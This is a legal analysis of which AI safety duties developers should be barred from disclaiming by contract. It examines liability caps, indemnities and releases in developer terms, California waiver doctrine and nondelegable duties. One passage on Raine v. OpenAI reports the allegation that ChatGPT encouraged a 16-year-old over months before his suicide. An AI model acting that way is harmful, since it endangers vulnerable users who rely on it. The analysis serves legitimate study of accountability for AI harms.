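# Which AI Safety Obligations Should Be Impossible to Disclaim by Contract

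## What AI developers' contracts disclaim and whom they bind

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. Developers sell access under written contracts to individuals who use a chatbot and to deployers, the businesses that build a model into their own products or use it to serve others. In both kinds of contract, the developer usually promises little about how the model will behave and limits what the customer can recover if something goes wrong. Many of these contracts also require the customer to pay when an outsider sues the developer.

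Software companies have used such terms for decades. They raise a harder problem in AI because a model's errors or misuse can injure people who never dealt with the developer, and because the developer often knows more than anyone else about what the model can do. The problem is deciding which safety duties should be non-disclaimable, meaning that the injured person can sue over a breach, or the state can punish it, regardless of any contract. A waiver is a term by which someone gives up a right to sue or recover damages.

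### One accident, two contracts

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a deployer that sells a home-repair app for $15 a month. A subscriber asks the app how to reconnect a gas heater. The model's answer is wrong, the app passes it on, and the resulting explosion injures the subscriber and a bystander on the sidewalk. The subscriber's losses come to $400,000 and the bystander's to $900,000. The deployer had paid the developer $60,000 in the year before the explosion.

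This accident involves two contracts. The first is between the developer and the deployer, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, are a typical example. Anthropic makes its promises in them to the "Customer", which is the deployer. The deployer's own customers are "Users", and the deployer must warn them not to rely on unchecked factual claims from the model. The second contract is between the deployer and the subscriber, who accepted the app's terms at sign-up and may have no agreement with the developer.

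The developer can still benefit from that second contract. OpenAI's consumer contract, *Terms of Use* (2026), names the company's suppliers and licensors as "intended third party beneficiaries" of the limits on liability, which lets those firms rely on the limits too. If the repair app's owner copied that clause, the subscriber would agree to limit claims against the developer without visiting the developer's website.

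The bystander signed neither contract, so neither can take away the bystander's claim. Only the injured person can waive their right to sue, though the developer and deployer can settle between themselves which of them will pay. Google (2026) comes closest to addressing people in the bystander's position. Its general terms of service, which took effect for US users on July 30, "don't create any legal rights for other people or organisations". That wording denies outsiders rights under the contract, but the bystander's claim arises from tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs, which lets injured people sue companies they have never dealt with.

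To win a claim that no contract can remove, the bystander must still show that the law holds one of the companies responsible. There are three main standards. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, for instance by selling the app without ever testing its answers about gas. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, such as leaving the app on sale after a string of reported explosions. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, though strict product liability would still require the bystander to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury.

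### What each clause removes

A warranty is a promise about quality. The law adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller never stated them, such as merchantability (the goods are fit for ordinary use) and fitness for the buyer's particular purpose. A warranty disclaimer removes these. OpenAI provides its consumer services "as is" and has users agree that they use its outputs at their "sole risk"; Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have nearly the same wording. In a September 2024 license, Meta offers Llama 3.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, "as is". Under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the licensee must also "assume any risks" of using the newer model. Business customers sometimes get slightly more. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, since replaced, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects.

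A disclaimer of this kind ends a lawsuit over a broken promise but does much less to one over carelessness. For the latter, developers rely on the liability cap, a term that limits the damages one party can recover from the other. The clause usually has two parts. One excludes categories of loss, such as lost profits and other knock-on losses (consequential damages), and the other sets a ceiling. OpenAI's consumer ceiling is the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the preceding 12 months. If the repair app used the same formula and a court enforced it, the subscriber would recover $180 of the $400,000. Anthropic's ceiling for business customers is the fees of the previous 12 months, so under those terms the deployer could recover at most $60,000 from the developer for its own losses. Anthropic's terms expressly apply this ceiling to both negligence and strict product liability. All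 of these ceilings depend on the price of the service, not on how much damage it can do.

Google's general terms make an exception to the liability limit for gross negligence and willful misconduct, as did OpenAI's 2025 business agreement. Anthropic's consumer and business terms contain no such exception. All three companies limit liability only as far as the law allows, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce such limits.

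A release ends a claim, while a cap only limits the damages. Under Meta's AI Verification Terms, people who supply photos of themselves to improve their AI-generated images "expressly waive and release any claim" that Meta has broken the Illinois or Texas law on biometric data. Anthropic's consumer terms, effective October 8, 2025, contain a broader and vaguer release. They put disputes under California law and add that "you waive any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". The same terms exclude every kind of damages, even direct ones, and in the next paragraph cap total damages at the greater of $100 and six months' payments. Read literally, the exclusion leaves no damages for the cap to limit, so it works as a release.

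None of these clauses affects the bystander's claim, but an indemnity can change who finally pays it. An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay the other's losses, including those from claims that outsiders bring. Suppose the bystander wins and the court orders the developer and the deployer to pay half of the $900,000 each. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required the deployer to cover any third-party claim "related to" its own application, including lawyers' fees, with no exception for accidents that OpenAI itself had caused. Under those terms, the deployer would owe the developer $450,000 on top of its own half. The cap would not reduce that amount, because OpenAI exempted indemnities from it, as Anthropic does in its commercial terms.

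Anthropic's version is narrower. A deployer must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the inputs that it or its users submit, or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. The scope of this clause is still open to dispute, since the subscriber's question about the heater was itself an input. The terms underlying business access to Google's Gemini models (Google, 2021) also require indemnity for any violation of Google's rules, one of which bans activities in which a failure "could lead to death, personal injury, or environmental damage". A repair app arguably breaks that rule by answering questions about gas, in which case the safety restriction also requires the deployer to indemnify Google.

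In return, the indemnities that OpenAI and Anthropic give their business customers mainly cover intellectual property claims, such as a copyright owner's lawsuit over a model's output. Neither company offers deployers a general indemnity for bodily injury. For accidents like the gas explosion, indemnity payments therefore go only from deployer to developer.

Consumers can owe indemnities too. OpenAI and Google ask for them only from businesses, but Anthropic's consumer terms require every user to cover losses arising from their "use of, or alleged use of" the service. If the subscriber had asked Anthropic's chatbot the heater question directly and the bystander had then sued Anthropic, the terms would have made the injured subscriber responsible for Anthropic's damages and legal costs. It is doubtful that anyone could collect, because an indemnity is worth very little if the person who owes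 it is judgment-proof, with too few assets and too little insurance to pay. The same is true of an indemnity from a small deployer facing $900,000 in claims.

Under an arbitration clause, the parties give up court and jury and accept a private arbitrator's decision, but the clause doesn't limit how much they can claim. A class-action waiver stops customers from combining their claims, which matters most when each claim is too small to pay for a lawyer. OpenAI's consumer terms have both, with 30 days after opening an account to opt out of arbitration and an exception for small claims court. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. Meta's terms for businesses that use its models through an API (a connection that lets one company's software call another's) also have both.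 The archive ConductAtlas, in *US users must arbitrate Claims with Meta*, quotes an arbitration clause from the version it captured on October 3, 2026, and also records a waiver of jury trials and class actions. Google sends disputes to the courts. Bystanders have not agreed to any of these terms, so they can sue in court.

| Terms | Ceiling on liability | Exception for gross negligence | Who must indemnify the developer | Where disputes go |
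|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers (January 2026) | Greater of 12 months' payments and $100 | None | Business users | Arbitration, with opt-out |
| Anthropic, consumers (October 2025) | Greater of six months' payments and $100 | None | Every user | San Francisco courts |
| Google, general US terms (July 2026) | Greater of 12 months' fees and $200 | Yes | Business users | Santa Clara County courts |
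| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025, since replaced) | 12 months' payments | Yes | Deployer | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, businesses (as of November 2026) | 12 months' fees | None | Deployer | Arbitration |
| Google, API customers (November 2021) | Six months' payments | None | Business users | Santa Clara County courts |

OpenAI's newer business agreement took effect on January 1, 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, it keeps the 12-month ceiling, mandatory arbitration and the intellectual-property indemnity.

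### Terms for coding agents

Unlike the repair app, which only gives advice, an AI agent edits files, runs programs and operates other software, often with nobody watching each step. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 contract documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers classified the clauses separately, then discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

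The main finding is a recurring bargain. Providers give users whatever rights they have in the code that the tool produces and, in the same documents, make users responsible for whether that code is correct and lawful. Several go further. Replit requires users to indemnify it for any loss that results from their use of the platform. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, asks for the same where a claim arises from unauthorized use, a legal violation or content the user submitted, and JetBrains extends its indemnity to both what users put in and what the tool gives back. Treude also reports Anthropic's ceiling of the greater of the amount paid and $100. (The full clause counts only the last six months of payments, so a long-standing subscriber gains nothing from earlier years.)

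One term in the study could improve safety. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against certain claims over its outputs, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. This gives deployers that want the indemnity a reason to leave the safeguards on.

Treude's sample of fourteen documents is small, and the study analyzes what the clauses provide, not whether a court would enforce them. For Anthropic, it covers the consumer terms, which don't govern businesses that buy access through the API. Still, the study seems right that the contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the service, however little the user decided or saw. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, customers are "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service". When they use models that control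 robots, they operate the hardware "completely at [their] own risk". If the repair app could open the gas valve itself, the contract would make the deployer responsible for the consequences of a decision that only the model had made.

### Three meanings of "impossible to disclaim"

Google tells its users that they have "certain rights that can't be limited by a contract". People who want a safety duty to have that status may mean any of three different things, and a law can achieve one without the others.

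They may mean that the duty itself stays in force. If a statute made developers test their models' answers about gas appliances and let a regulator fine those that skipped the tests, the developer and deployer could not cancel that duty by agreement. But the subscriber might still collect only $180, because a duty that the state enforces does not automatically give injured people a right to sue.

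Or they may mean that the victim's claim survives the contract. The subscriber could then seek the full $400,000 despite having clicked "I agree". The bystander already has this protection, so the rule would help only the people who signed: subscribers and, if it extends to businesses, deployers suing over their own losses.

The remaining possibility is that the developer cannot shift the cost to another company. Without that restriction, a bystander can win in court and collect in full, yet the developer may pay nothing because the deployer reimburses it. This hardly matters to the bystander as long as someone pays, but it makes the prospect of liability less likely to make the developer more careful.

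Current contracts combine these protections differently. Google does not limit customers' claims if it was grossly negligent, but the indemnity it requires from business users has no exception for its gross negligence. Anthropic's commercial terms are nearly the reverse. A deployer need not indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct or violation of law, but the cap on what the deployer can recover for its own losses has no exception for these.

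## When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

Judges refuse to enforce a contract term that conflicts strongly enough with public policy, even against someone who read and signed it. Public policy here means the interests that a state's law protects regardless of what private parties agree to. Each US state has its own version of this rule. California's matters most for AI because several large developers have chosen the state's law or its courts. OpenAI and Anthropic both put their consumer terms under California law.

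The California rule rests on section 1668 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872. Contracts are "against the policy of the law" if they aim, "directly or indirectly", to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for willful injury to a person or property, or for a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". The section doesn't list ordinary carelessness, which many accident claims against an AI company would allege.

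For decades, California judges disagreed about whether a contract could waive liability for negligence. Some voided every such waiver, while others read "violation of law" as covering only breaches of statutes. They agreed that a waiver could not stand if it affected "the public interest", and in 1963 the state's highest court explained how to decide whether one did.

### Ordinary negligence and the public interest

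Hugo Tunkl entered a University of California research hospital in 1956. As a condition of admission, he signed a release of any claim over its employees' negligence, so long as the hospital had chosen those employees with care. He later sued over his treatment by two of its doctors, and his widow carried on the case after his death. The California Supreme Court, in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), unanimously held the release invalid. It listed six features of transactions in which such terms fail:

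1. The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
2. Its service is of great importance to the public, and often a practical necessity for some people.
3. It offers the service to anyone who asks, or to anyone who meets certain standards.
4. Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive bargaining advantage.
5. It uses a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract (an adhesion contract) and gives customers no way to pay more for protection against negligence.
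6. The customer's person or property comes under the business's control and is exposed to its carelessness.

The hospital's release had all six features, but the court said that "some" would be enough, without saying how many or which matter most. It also allowed voluntary bargains in which one side accepts a risk in return for something. Later California courts voided negligence waivers used by landlords, banks, child-care providers, car repair shops and a harbor that rented boat berths. They upheld waivers for gyms, ski resorts, motor races and skydiving because those services are not essential. The California Supreme Court collected these cases in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007).

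### The six factors and a chatbot subscription

No court appears to have applied these factors to a chatbot yet. Suppose the subscriber in the gas heater example had asked a general-purpose chatbot directly, paying the same $15 a month under terms like OpenAI's. The factors would help a court decide whether to enforce the $180 cap.

Running a chatbot is probably a type of business suitable for regulation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in mid-October. Lawsuits are weaker evidence than the detailed health code that already governed hospitals in 1963, but the factor depends on whether people think the business is suitable for regulation, so a chatbot company can't avoid it just because legislators have been slow to act.

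Necessity is the hardest factor to judge. The subscriber could have called a technician, and OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat its outputs as a substitute for professional advice, which it could cite as evidence that nobody has to depend on the service. But a boat berth isn't a matter of life and death either, and some people can't afford the professional whom the chatbot replaces. The answer may also change as people rely more on chatbots. The court in *Tunkl* called the social forces behind the idea of public interest "volatile and dynamic".

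Whether the service is open to the public is much easier to decide. OpenAI accepts anyone aged 13 or over, though users under 18 need a parent's permission. The court in Tunkl treated a hospital as serving the public even though it admitted only patients who suited its research.

The evidence on bargaining power is mixed. Users can't negotiate the terms, but they can switch to another chatbot, whereas a patient being admitted to a hospital could hardly go looking for another one. Switching gains users little, though, because the main competitors cap their liability at similarly low amounts. Still, the court tied bargaining advantage to how essential the service is, so any doubt about whether chatbots are essential also casts doubt on the company's bargaining advantage.

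The form of the contract clearly counts against the developer. OpenAI's terms give users no way to pay extra for protection against negligence.

Control depends on what the product does. A chatbot that only gives advice fits this factor badly, since a user who reads its answer and then repairs a heater still controls the heater. The factor fits an agent better if it can move a user's money or open a gas valve, because the user has handed over property much as a driver leaves a car at a repair shop. OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents called Dots in ChatGPT in fall 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

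A court could reasonably enforce or void the waiver for a chatbot that only answers questions, but the argument for voiding it is much stronger for agents.

Two of the hospital's defenses would probably appeal to AI developers too. The hospital argued that charity patients deserved less protection than paying ones. The court rejected that distinction, which should help people who use chatbots for free. The hospital also argued that research medicine had no settled standards of care. The court replied that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would take the experimental setting into account. OpenAI's terms likewise describe AI and machine learning as "rapidly evolving". On the court's reasoning, rapid change may make negligence harder to prove, but it doesn't justify a waiver.

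### Gross negligence

The 2007 Santa Barbara case arose from the drowning of Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with cerebral palsy and epilepsy, at a city summer camp. Her mother had told the city that Katie was prone to seizures, often in water, and had signed a release covering "any negligent act". Katie had a mild seizure about an hour before she drowned. The counselor assigned to watch her looked away for no more than 15 seconds, during which Katie disappeared from view.

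A lower court had upheld the release for ordinary negligence, and the California Supreme Court left that ruling in place. But it held that a release of future gross negligence is generally unenforceable, so the parents' gross negligence claim could proceed. The court focused on how serious the misconduct was, not on whether summer camps are essential, reasoning that the law should not protect a party that fails to meet even a minimal standard of care. An injured chatbot user could therefore defeat a waiver by proving gross negligence, even if none of the six public-interest factors were in the user's favor.

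The city objected that section 1668 doesn't mention gross negligence, and two justices agreed that a general ban was a matter for the legislature. The majority answered that the same objection would have ruled out the 1963 decision, which also went beyond the statute's words. The case concerned recreational programs, but in 2025 the same court described the case's rule as categorical.

This protection depends on what the victim can prove. California's definition of gross negligence includes a "want of even scant care", so a developer that ran some safety tests, even poor ones, could cite them as evidence of some care. The victim would have to show that the testing was so inadequate that it was still an extreme departure from what a reasonable developer would do.

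### Deliberate harm and damage caps between businesses

Most of the AI terms described so far cap liability rather than eliminate it. Developers could argue that section 1668 doesn't apply to caps, since a company that owes $180 is not exempt from responsibility. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument for willful injury in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (2025).

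New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract ruled out damages for lost profits and capped other damages at the revenue from the product over the previous 24 months. According to the complaint, VanLaw secretly promised Trader Joe's that it would copy the sauce and sell it directly, and Trader Joe's then ended its relationship with New England Country Foods. New England Country Foods sued VanLaw for $6 million in lost profits, plus punitive damages. A federal trial court dismissed the case because the contract excluded all the damages the company sought, and the appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether such a limit was valid.

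The court held unanimously that it was not. It wrote that the legislature did not intend to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". VanLaw had asked for a case-by-case approach because both companies were commercial entities that had bargained over the terms. The court rejected that approach, so a deployer gets the same protection against willful injury as a consumer.

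Businesses can still limit what they owe for a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. Suppose a developer breaches its agreement by cutting off the repair app's access because another customer will pay more for the computing power. The deployer's $60,000 ceiling would probably hold unless it was unconscionable (grossly unfair) or the developer also broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, for instance by deliberately wrecking the deployer's relationships with its own customers. The California Supreme Court acknowledged that telling these situations apart can be a "nuanced question". It also assumed, without deciding, that New England Country Foods had alleged "willful injury".

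Businesses can still, for the most part, use contracts to limit their liability to each other for ordinary negligence. The 2025 opinion describes disputes over a study of food disinfection equipment and an oil well blowout. In both, appeals courts applied the 1963 factors to limits on negligence claims and upheld the limits. A deployer would struggle to defeat a similar limit, since it chose to build a business on the model and presumably could have bought insurance.

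### How far a contract can excuse each level of fault

Lawyers outside California often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Under Section 195, a term is unenforceable if it exempts a party from liability for harm caused intentionally or recklessly. A term that excuses negligence can be enforced, except in certain relationships. For example, an employer can't use one against an injured employee, and a business with a duty of public service can't use one against the people it must serve.

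| Level of fault | Example from the repair app | California | Restatement section 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Never testing the answers about gas | Waiver can stand unless it affects the public interest | Waiver can stand outside protected relationships |
| Gross negligence | Leaving the app on sale after a string of reported explosions | Release generally fails; a cap probably does too | Not addressed separately |
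| Recklessness | Switching off a safety filter while knowing that explosions will very probably follow | Release fails; a cap probably does too | Waiver fails |
| Intent | Giving out instructions in order to cause an explosion | Release and cap both fail | Waiver fails |

California and the Restatement differ most over gross negligence. Recklessness means deliberately doing something when you know, or should know, that harm is highly probable, whereas a person can be grossly negligent without ever having thought about the danger. Under the Restatement's wording, a developer that was oblivious to an obvious hazard could still enforce its waiver, although some states avoid this problem by defining gross negligence as recklessness. The California Supreme Court found that most states refuse to enforce releases of liability for gross negligence, but it also found a few decisions from Illinois,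 Florida, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania that enforced them against participants in motor races.

The table says "probably" because the 2025 ruling on caps covered only willful injury. But the court relied on a general agreement among judges and legal scholars that caps and full releases fail in the same circumstances, and it cited a Nebraska case that treats the two alike for gross negligence. Whether caps fail for gross negligence matters most to customers whose contracts, like Anthropic's, make no exception for it.

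Section 1668 also makes it much harder for a contract to excuse negligence that breaks a law. In a 2003 case that the California Supreme Court discusses, a state agency's contract with a health plan ruled out all money damages. An appeals court voided that clause because it would have excused violations of a welfare statute. In 2024 another appeals court refused to let a commercial landlord limit its liability for failing to disclose asbestos.

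Legislatures can use this to protect a safety duty from waivers. If a statute required developers to test their models' answers about gas, a contract could not simply excuse a developer that carelessly skipped the tests. The subscriber would still need a right to sue, which the statute might not provide. The section's ban on excusing fraud works the same way and matters most for what developers disclose about dangerous capabilities.

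These three California rulings don't settle who finally pays, because they concern releases and caps between an injured party and the defendant, not indemnities. A deployer asked to pay for a developer's gross negligence could argue that the indemnity "indirectly" exempts the developer from responsibility. This fits the wording of section 1668, but a court might answer that the developer is still fully responsible to the person it hurt.

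### Warnings that work without a waiver

A company can also benefit from its terms even if no one has given up a right. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit about firearms and its summary included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

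Walters had not asked ChatGPT anything, and Riehl could not sign away Walters's rights. But OpenAI's warnings to Riehl helped determine whether the output was defamatory. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the output that way. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, knew that chatbots invent things, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The think tank AEI notes that ChatGPT had also told Riehl it could not open the link he provided.

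The warnings therefore defeated a third party's claim, which a waiver could not have done. They worked because defamation depends on what the audience believes. The ruling is narrow because it depended on one unusually well-informed reader, and the court also found that Walters had failed to prove fault or recoverable damages. The case would have been much harder if the reader had trusted the summary and repeated it on air.

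Warnings are far less effective against physical harm. If the developer warns that answers about gas may be wrong, the subscriber might call a technician, and the warning could help the developer argue that it took reasonable care or that the subscriber was partly to blame. But the bystander never saw the warning and could not have acted on it. If the subscriber ignores it, the sidewalk is as dangerous as before. A court should therefore ask whether the warning made the accident less likely, and should not give it weight merely because the subscriber clicked "I agree".

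### OpenAI's terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI, in its response that November, denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

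OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. It attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its rules forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that the company cited its age rule and the clause making use "at your sole risk". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

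The misuse argument is about causation and blame, and the terms are at most evidence for it. A rule against discussing self-harm shows what OpenAI told its users, but a jury could still find that the company expected some of them to break the rule and should have designed for that. The instruction not to rely on outputs as a "sole source of truth" is the kind of warning that helped OpenAI in Georgia. It fits badly here because the family blames what their lawyer called "months of encouragement from ChatGPT", rather than a false fact that Adam believed.

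Only the sole-risk clause resembles a waiver, and a court might not enforce it. Adam was a minor, and section 6710 of California's Family Code lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts. The family could also argue that the clause fails the public-interest test or that OpenAI was grossly negligent.

The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this yet. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a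 product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the families may lose their strict liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was negligent.

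## Duties a developer keeps after delegating the work

A developer's carelessness is harder to prove if another company did the careless work. AI developers hire outside firms to test their models, and they rent the computers the models run on. Suppose the developer in the gas heater example had paid a lab to check the model's answers about gas appliances, but the lab skipped most of the checks and reported that the model had passed. When the bystander sues, the developer can reply that it chose a reputable lab and had no reason to doubt the report.

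That defense often works because a business that hires an independent contractor normally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, whereas an employer is automatically liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job (vicarious liability). The usual justification, as the California Supreme Court's *Privette v. Superior Court* describes it, is that the contractor runs its own business and can include the cost of precautions and insurance in its price. The hirer remains liable for its own negligence, such as choosing a lab it knew was incompetent.

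A company that owes a nondelegable duty can hire a contractor to do the work, and usually does, but it stays liable if the contractor's carelessness injures someone.

### Exceptions in the Restatement

American courts recognize many duties of this kind. The Massachusetts case *Santella v. Whynott* notes that the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, repeats an old description of the general rule as only a "preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". Sections 416 to 429 list those exceptions. California law generally follows the list, according to *Smith v. Lucky Stores*, which calls the exceptions "partly overlapping".

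| Restatement sections | Work for which the hirer stays liable |
|---|---|
| 416, 427, 427A | Work that is dangerous in itself or unless someone takes special precautions |
| 417, 418 | Work in public places and the upkeep of roads |
| 419–421 | A landlord's repairs and the upkeep of shared parts of a building |
| 422, 422A | Building work on the hirer's land, and digging that removes support from a neighbor's |
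| 423 | Making or maintaining equipment for activities that threaten death or serious injury |
| 424 | Safety precautions that a statute or regulation requires |
| 425 | Upkeep of business premises open to the public, and of some goods supplied to others |
| 427B | Work likely to involve a trespass or a nuisance |
| 428 | Work that the hirer may do only under a public franchise |
| 429 | Services that people reasonably believe the hirer itself is providing |

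Section 426 limits these exceptions. The hirer isn't liable for carelessness unrelated to the risk the job normally creates. For example, the developer isn't liable if a lab technician runs over a pedestrian on the way to a testing session.

### Failed brakes

The California Supreme Court's *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) shows how the doctrine works. Maloney had stopped in a left-turn lane when Rath's brakes failed and Rath's car hit hers. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and installed a hydraulic hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel and ruptured. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic would have spotted the fault.

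The court agreed that Rath had not been careless, but it held her liable anyway. It relied on sections 423 and 424 to hold that a car owner could not delegate the duty to take reasonable care of the brakes, which California's Vehicle Code required to be in working order. The court reasoned that Rath benefited from the car, chose the mechanic, and could insist on one able to pay for mistakes. She could also demand an indemnity and buy insurance. The same reasons apply to a developer that hires a testing lab.

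Maloney also asked for strict liability, but the court refused. It worried about accidents with several causes, such as a brake failure combined with a broken stoplight, and thought that only the legislature could write rules for them all. Breach of a nondelegable duty still requires someone's negligence. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, another brake case, the California Supreme Court (1968) explained that an owner does not breach the duty if neither the owner nor the mechanics were negligent.

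### People in the defendant's care

English courts have a narrower version for people who depend on an institution. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council had hired a contractor, which supplied the swimming teacher and lifeguard. The court held that the council would be liable if they had been negligent. Apart from cases about highways and hazardous work, it identified five features of a nondelegable duty:

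1. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, as patients, children and prisoners are.
2. An existing relationship puts the victim in the defendant's care and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect them.
3. The victim has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or hires someone.
4. The defendant has handed a contractor part of that protective duty, along with the control over the victim that goes with it.
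5. The contractor was negligent in doing that very job.

The fourth feature excludes many cases. For example, the court approved an earlier ruling that an education authority was not liable for a careless taxi firm, because the authority's duty was only to arrange school transport, not to provide it.

In February 2026, a majority of the High Court of Australia held in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* that a delegate's intentional crime can breach a nondelegable duty, overruling a 2003 decision to the extent that it said otherwise. The majority found that the diocese had owed such a duty to a 13-year-old boy whom a priest sexually assaulted in 1969. The victim still had to show a special relationship of care or responsibility and a foreseeable risk of harm. Lander & Rogers' *Non-delegable duty expanded* reports that a state statute then reduced the damages from A$636,480 to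 A$335,960. A duty can therefore survive delegation even when legislation limits the damages for breaching it.

Justice Edelman's opinion, quoted in Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026), extends the rule beyond personal injury. An organization that takes responsibility for someone's goods or land may be liable if an outsider intentionally damages them. For AI, this matters most when a contractor's employee commits sabotage or theft rather than being careless.

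### Nondelegable does not mean non-disclaimable

If a duty is nondelegable, the developer cannot escape liability by arguing that it hired someone competent. The developer may still be able to disclaim the duty, because nondelegability does not void a victim's waiver. Nor does it stop the developer from recovering its losses from the contractor.

If a court decides that the developer's duty to test answers about gas is nondelegable, the bystander, who signed nothing, can collect the full $900,000 from the developer even though the lab made the mistake. Proof that the lab was careless also makes the developer liable to the subscriber, but the $180 cap still applies to the subscriber's $400,000 claim unless section 1668, the public-interest test or some other rule makes the cap unenforceable.

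The developer can also try to recover its losses from the lab. Lord Blackburn, an English judge whom the UK Supreme Court quotes, explained in 1881 that a hirer may "stipulate for an indemnity" from the contractor but cannot "relieve himself from liability to those injured". In *Maloney*, the court held the owner liable partly because the owner could demand an indemnity. If the lab cannot pay, the developer bears the loss, so the developer has a reason to hire a lab with good insurance. A legislature that wants the developer to bear the loss in every case has to restrict the indemnity separately.

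A duty can also be delegable even when liability for breaching it can't be waived. California law generally doesn't let a developer waive liability for its own gross negligence, but a developer that carefully chose a lab to do the work might not be liable for the lab's gross negligence unless the duty is nondelegable.

A contract can sometimes prevent a nondelegable duty from arising. The duty in *Woodland* depends on what the defendant took responsibility for, so a developer might write that it merely "arranges" independent testing. A court could look past the label, but the wording would help the developer. It would help much less against a statute that requires the developer to test. Section 1668 would also help the subscriber attack the cap in that case, so a statutory duty might be both nondelegable and impossible to disclaim, for separate reasons.

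### Testing, hosting, filters and AI monitors

Safety testing fits an existing category of nondelegable duty if a statute requires the developer to carry out specified tests for other people's safety. If the developer outsources those tests, Section 424 would make it liable for the testing lab's negligence, much as the Vehicle Code made Rath liable for her mechanic's.

Without a statute, the argument is weaker. The danger to the public comes from releasing a chatbot, not from testing its answers beforehand. Section 423 covers equipment used in activities that threaten death or serious injury. A model that operates gas valves could plausibly count as such equipment, but a model that gives advice would be harder to include. *Woodland* offers little help because the public isn't in the developer's care. The court in that case approved a decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside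 laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, since the person tested was not the hospital's patient.

It would be odd if a developer could reduce its liability by moving its testing staff to another company. Lord Sumption noted in *Woodland* that schools' own employees had once done most of the work now given to contractors, and that the schools would have been vicariously liable for them. The same reasoning supports extending the non-delegable duty in *Woodland* to a developer that replaces an internal testing team with an outside lab.

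Covering model weights hosted by another company would require extending the developer's duties further. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a cloud company's poor security lets a criminal steal the weights and use the model in an attack. The victims have no relationship with the developer, and the harm happens far from either company's computers.

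The closest precedents concern dangerous things kept on land. The UK Supreme Court discusses an Australian case in which fire escaped from one property and destroyed goods stored next door. The Australian judges reasoned that people outside the premises depended on whoever controlled the hazard inside. The public similarly depends on a developer to guard dangerous weights. But unlike an escaped fire, stolen weights hurt someone only if the thief makes a further decision to do so. *AA* weakens the objection that the duty never covers deliberate crimes, though only for defendants who already owe a duty. Justice Edelman's reference to "goods or land" might protect a customer who stored property with a developer, but it does not protect strangers whom a thief later attacks.

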